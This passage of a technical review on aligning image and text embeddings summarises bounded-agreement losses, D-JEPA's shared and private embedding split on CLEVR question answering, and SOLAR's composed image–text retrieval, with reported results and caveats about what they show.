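Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity through Bounded Agreement*, propose a compromise that pulls a pair's normalised embeddings together only when they are too far apart. For a pair at distance $d$, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\,d-\delta)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerance. A colour block shows what this allows. At a tolerance of 0.5, an image embedding can use up to 23 per cent of its squared length for colour without any penalty.

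In their controlled comparisons, a moderate tolerance worked better than exact alignment or very weak alignment. Adding the method to CLIP-based retrieval also improved results on COCO. The right caption ranked first for 81.9 per cent of images, up from 79.9, and the right image ranked first for 68.0 per cent of captions, up from 65.0. But retrieval depends on what images and captions share, so these gains don't show that the embeddings kept more unshared information. The method also adds a term that spreads out the embeddings within each modality, which could account for part of the improvement.

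### When the text is a question

Shihata reports one of the largest drops in accuracy after alignment, in an experiment that pairs CLEVR's rendered scenes with questions about their objects, such as how many blue cubes are behind a cylinder. A question describes very little of the image, and many different questions could be asked about the same image.

Shihata's method, D-JEPA, divides each modality's embedding into a shared part and a private part. An alignment loss pulls only the shared parts together. The private part learns to predict features of hidden portions of its own input, with the shared part as context. A penalty discourages the two parts from varying together, so that they don't store the same information. As in Shihata's synthetic experiment, the alignment loss uses no false pairs, unlike CLIP's.

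The encoders take features from frozen DINOv2 and BERT models as input, and a probe then predicts the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the probe receives image features, question features or both.

| Features | Image only | Question only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frozen features | 20.8 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
| Alignment alone | 20.5 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Alignment and masked prediction, undivided | 21.3 | 29.1 | 28.0 |
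| D-JEPA | 21.0 | 39.1 | 39.6 |

Almost all the loss from alignment was in the question features. A linear model predicted the type of question with an $R^2$ of 0.96 from the original text features, but only 0.16 from the aligned ones. For the objects mentioned in the question, $R^2$ fell from 0.84 to 0.08. The image probe's accuracy barely changed, but that is weak evidence that alignment preserved the image features. An image alone is little help in predicting the answer to an unknown question, so the probe's accuracy could hardly have fallen much further even if alignment had removed many visual details.

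D-JEPA recovered most of the loss, though its score with both modalities was still below that of the original question features alone. Shihata also replaced the private part of each question's embedding with one from another example, which changed 71 per cent of the predictions. Replacing the private part of the image embedding changed 35 per cent. These changes show that the classifier uses the private parts, which an ordinary probe result would not show.

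Removing the masked-prediction loss from D-JEPA lowered accuracy from 39.6 to 35.4 per cent, still far above the 21.3 per cent for alignment alone. The private part of a representation seems able to keep much of the information about the question even when no loss explicitly rewards predicting it, as long as alignment doesn't act on that part. This is only moderate evidence, because results without the masked-prediction loss varied by more than 6 percentage points between runs.

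Shihata says the CLEVR experiment doesn't test the theorem about information loss. The theorem concerns embeddings that have become aligned, and the embeddings in this experiment never did. On a scale where 1 means the two modalities' patterns of similarity match perfectly, the embeddings trained with the alignment loss scored 0.016, compared with 0.004 for randomly shuffled pairs. The experiment shows what can happen when an alignment loss is applied to poorly matched pairs. It has limited relevance to CLIP's image encoder, because captions describe their images and the information lost in this experiment was in the text.

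### Searching with a picture and a description

*SOLAR* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a retrieval task that needs both modalities. A shopper might search with a photograph of the front of a T-shirt and a description of the back. The right result could be a photograph of the back with a description of the front. The two photographs don't match, and neither do the two descriptions, but each photograph and its description together represent the same shirt.

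SOLAR trains on 800,000 unlabelled image–text pairs from the web. It first learns which image patches and words express content shared by both modalities, by comparing each one with the embedding of the whole text or image. A contrastive loss aligns only these shared parts, while two other losses preserve the patterns of similarity that single-modality models find in the images and texts. In the second stage, SOLAR hides parts of each pair to create new examples. An example counts as a match if the hidden content appears in both modalities, since the overall meaning should remain intact, and as a mismatch if it appears in only one, since information is lost.

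Yang and colleagues built a test of 214 examples, each with a matching pair and a deliberately similar wrong one. The main score averages how highly the model ranks the matching pair among about a million others and how often it prefers that pair to the wrong one. SOLAR with CLIP encoders scored 87.7. A baseline that combined the results from CLIP's separate image and text encoders, without further training, scored 75.6. The best of the much larger vision-language models scored 80.6. On the second measure, SOLAR chose correctly 84.6 per cent of the time and the CLIP baseline did so 71.0 per cent of the time.

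Another experiment shows the contrastive loss's effect more clearly, because it kept the fusion network and the second stage of training. Yang and colleagues took a version of SOLAR built on DINOv2 and a text encoder, and replaced the whole first stage with an ordinary contrastive loss. The final score fell from 86.5 to 81.5, compared with 84.9 when they removed only the loss that preserves each modality's complete content. Keeping unshared information therefore seems to help, but most of the 5-point drop came from losing other parts of the first stage, such as learning which content is shared. The test also somewhat favours SOLAR, since Yang and colleagues designed both around moving information between image and text.
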